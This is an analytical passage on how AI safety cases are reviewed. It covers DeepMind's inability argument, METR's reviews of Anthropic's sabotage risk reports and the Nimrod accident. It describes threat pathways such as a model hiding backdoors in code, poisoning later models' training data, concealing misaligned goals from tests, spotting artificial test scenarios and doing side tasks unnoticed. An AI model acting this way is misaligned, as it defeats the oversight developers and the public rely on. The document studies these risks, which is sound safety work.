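- The case presents itself as an inability argument, but relies on human oversight like a control argument, which is an argument that safeguards would contain a dangerous model.

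The last two points are among the most damaging. An inability argument is supposed to hold even without safeguards. But DeepMind's first premise is plausible only if oversight works, because a model would not need stealth without oversight. An unstructured reading was enough to find this objection, and weeks of structured work added little to it.

The review cannot show how much the structured method contributed, because Barrett and colleagues do not report how many doubts came from each phase and no comparison group kept reading without structure. The team had also finished studying CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before, so they may already have been reading with those rules in mind. The later work clearly added detail, such as the check of DeepMind's sources and the overlap between the tests.

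### Counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case does not have to show that the system is dangerous. The reviewers used theirs to argue that DeepMind relied too heavily on tests of behaviour, on human oversight, and on evidence about the finished model rather than the organisation that runs it.

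Part of the first counter-case is that testing alone cannot establish very low risks. Safety-critical industries often require failure probabilities of around one in a billion. To be 95% confident that a system met that target, a developer would need about three billion independent trials without a failure, because a system that fails once in a billion trials has about a 5% chance of passing three billion. Even that many trials would not help if the model behaved differently in tests. DeepMind had not set such a target, so the calculation does not prove that its model was unsafe, but it does show that a handful of tests cannot, without other evidence, establish that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

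The third counter-case covers problems beyond the model itself. For example, developers update models between major releases, so a test result for one version may not apply to the next. An internally deployed model might also have access to the code that tests it. These objections apply to almost any AI safety case, and Barrett and colleagues say the gaps they found reflect the state of the field rather than a failing unique to DeepMind.

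### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had much better access to Anthropic than Barrett and colleagues had to DeepMind. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked from redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, gives the fullest account of the process.

Anthropic's report covered eight pathways from sabotage by the model to catastrophe, such as hiding backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It also made four general claims that counted against all eight. One was that the model very probably could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR graded each claim on whether the reasoning supported it, whether the report gave enough information, and whether METR agreed.

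METR found significant problems in the reasoning behind seven of the 15 claims it graded. It still agreed, at least mostly, with 14 of them, and was uncertain only about the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals. It also agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. The reviewers said their confidence came partly from Opus 4.6 having already been public for weeks without a major incident, evidence that would not have existed before release.

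Three of the eight pathways were weak because they all relied on Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests for misaligned goals. METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that the model could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. A diagram might have made this shared dependence easier to see, but the reviewers found it by working through numbered claims and quoted passages.

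They also found that the new report had left out an assumption. The 2025 pilot report had stated that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale. If that assumption is false, the argument that the model would not sabotage research at other companies is much weaker. The reviewers noticed the omission because they knew the earlier report. Someone who looked only at the new argument, in any format, would have seen no sign that an assumption was missing.

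The report said that none of the 16 Anthropic employees surveyed believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. But five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. It could check the original answers because they were in another Anthropic document. An evidence node labelled "Staff survey: 0 of 16" would have hidden the changed answers just as the report's sentence did.

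### What outsiders could check

Anthropic gave METR five passages that it had redacted from the public report and answered more than two dozen questions. Some answers settled METR's objections. In another, Anthropic disclosed flaws in an experiment that had probably overstated the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

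Anthropic also revised its report after reading a draft of the review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. The revision improved the report but removed some evidence of how good it had been without outside help. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommends the earlier review, which covers the report as METR first received it.

Access varied from review to review. In May, METR (2026) again published an original and an updated version of a review, this time of Anthropic's argument about automated research. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They agreed that the risk from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

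In November, METR had much wider access, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The accompanying study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from the study. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

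| Review | Material the reviewers had | What the public cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, April 2026 | Published papers and brief contact with DeepMind | Any hazard analysis that DeepMind kept private |
| METR, March 2026 | An unredacted report and private answers | The answers that settled some objections |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | The internal report alone | Material that appeared only in the internal report |
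| METR, November 2026 | A private report and extensive internal data | Most of the most informative evidence |

The form of the argument also limits what a reviewer can check. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic claims that severe and pervasive misalignment it does not know about is "very unlikely", and supports this with four sub-claims. It calls such misalignment "unlikely" in two of them and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. The conclusion is stronger than any sub-claim, which is reasonable only if the four lines of reasoning provide at least partly separate evidence. A reviewer cannot tell whether they do from the numbering, and could not tell from arrows in a diagram either.

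Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more broadly that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. METR raised a similar objection in March, when it found few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. Reviewers can test a prediction that the model will fail a specific task, whether it appears in a diagram or a paragraph.

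### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Leveson blames confirmation bias, which Hobbs also suspected in authors who use GSN. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that trying to show that a system is safe affects what evidence people look for and how they interpret it. Her remedy is to try to show that the system is unsafe, an approach Barrett and colleagues adopted in their review.

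The best-known example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod in the years before, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

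Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. The people preparing the safety case treated it largely as paperwork to confirm that assumption. They left roughly 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. No choice of notation could have prevented these failures of effort and honesty, and an independent adviser did not prevent them either.

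Feakins and colleagues defend safety cases by distinguishing "paper safety" from proper practice, which builds the case on risk management throughout a system's life. The distinction is sensible, but the defence is partly circular, because defenders can say of any failed safety case that it did not follow proper practice. BAE Systems was an experienced contractor in an industry that already required safety cases, so familiarity with the method was not enough to ensure a sound one.

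Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Both sides agree that evidence is important, but they disagree about whether people who must finish with an argument for safety will collect it fairly. The Nimrod safety case gives Greenblatt's side some support.

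As a possible remedy, reviewers could read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not to accompany them, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. This history does not show that reading both would fail. The counter-cases about DeepMind suggest that an opposing argument can be useful, although a single review cannot show whether such arguments lead to better decisions.

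### The drawing and the author

One way to separate the effects of drawing from those of the author's incentives is to ask whether a fault would remain if someone rewrote the diagram as a numbered outline. Most of the faults in DeepMind's case would remain, because an outline could have the same undefined terms, missing hazards and inflated description of the evidence. Anthropic's report had some similar weaknesses, including a dropped assumption and an overstated survey result.

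The overly broad top claim is the fault most likely to have been caused by the diagram. Authors keep the text in boxes short, so they can easily lose scope and hedging. Anthropic's August report has room for both in a heading, which uses 25 words to specify the threats, the setting and the types of misalignment it covers, and concludes only that harm is "likely to be mitigated". But DeepMind chose its broad wording deliberately, and it could have restricted the claim to scheming and restored "almost certainly" by adding six words.

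Barrett and colleagues wrote their counter-cases in CAE, the notation DeepMind had used, but with the opposite aim. If CAE made people look only for reassurance, it should have made the counter-cases harder to write. Their experience suggests that the author's aim matters more than the notation. BlackBerry QNX's experience suggests the same, since it found problems after it began asking its engineers for counterexamples. Neither example isolates the effect of the author's aim, because DeepMind and its reviewers were different people, and BlackBerry QNX also changed its notation.

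DeepMind's authors published ten of the doubts about their argument themselves. They still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. An author whose employer wants to release a model has a reason to treat such doubts as tolerable. Reviewers have biases too. Barrett and colleagues set out to find fault, and they held the case to the standard for a deployment decision even though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. The number of doubts they found is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the model was.

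They recommend that reviewers assess the risks themselves before reading the developer's assessment, and that the assessment list the company as its author rather than named employees, so that criticism is less personal. These measures address bias, but they don't ensure that the review happens before release. Opus 4.6 was already public when METR began its official review on February 11, 2026, so even a critical finding could not have delayed its release.
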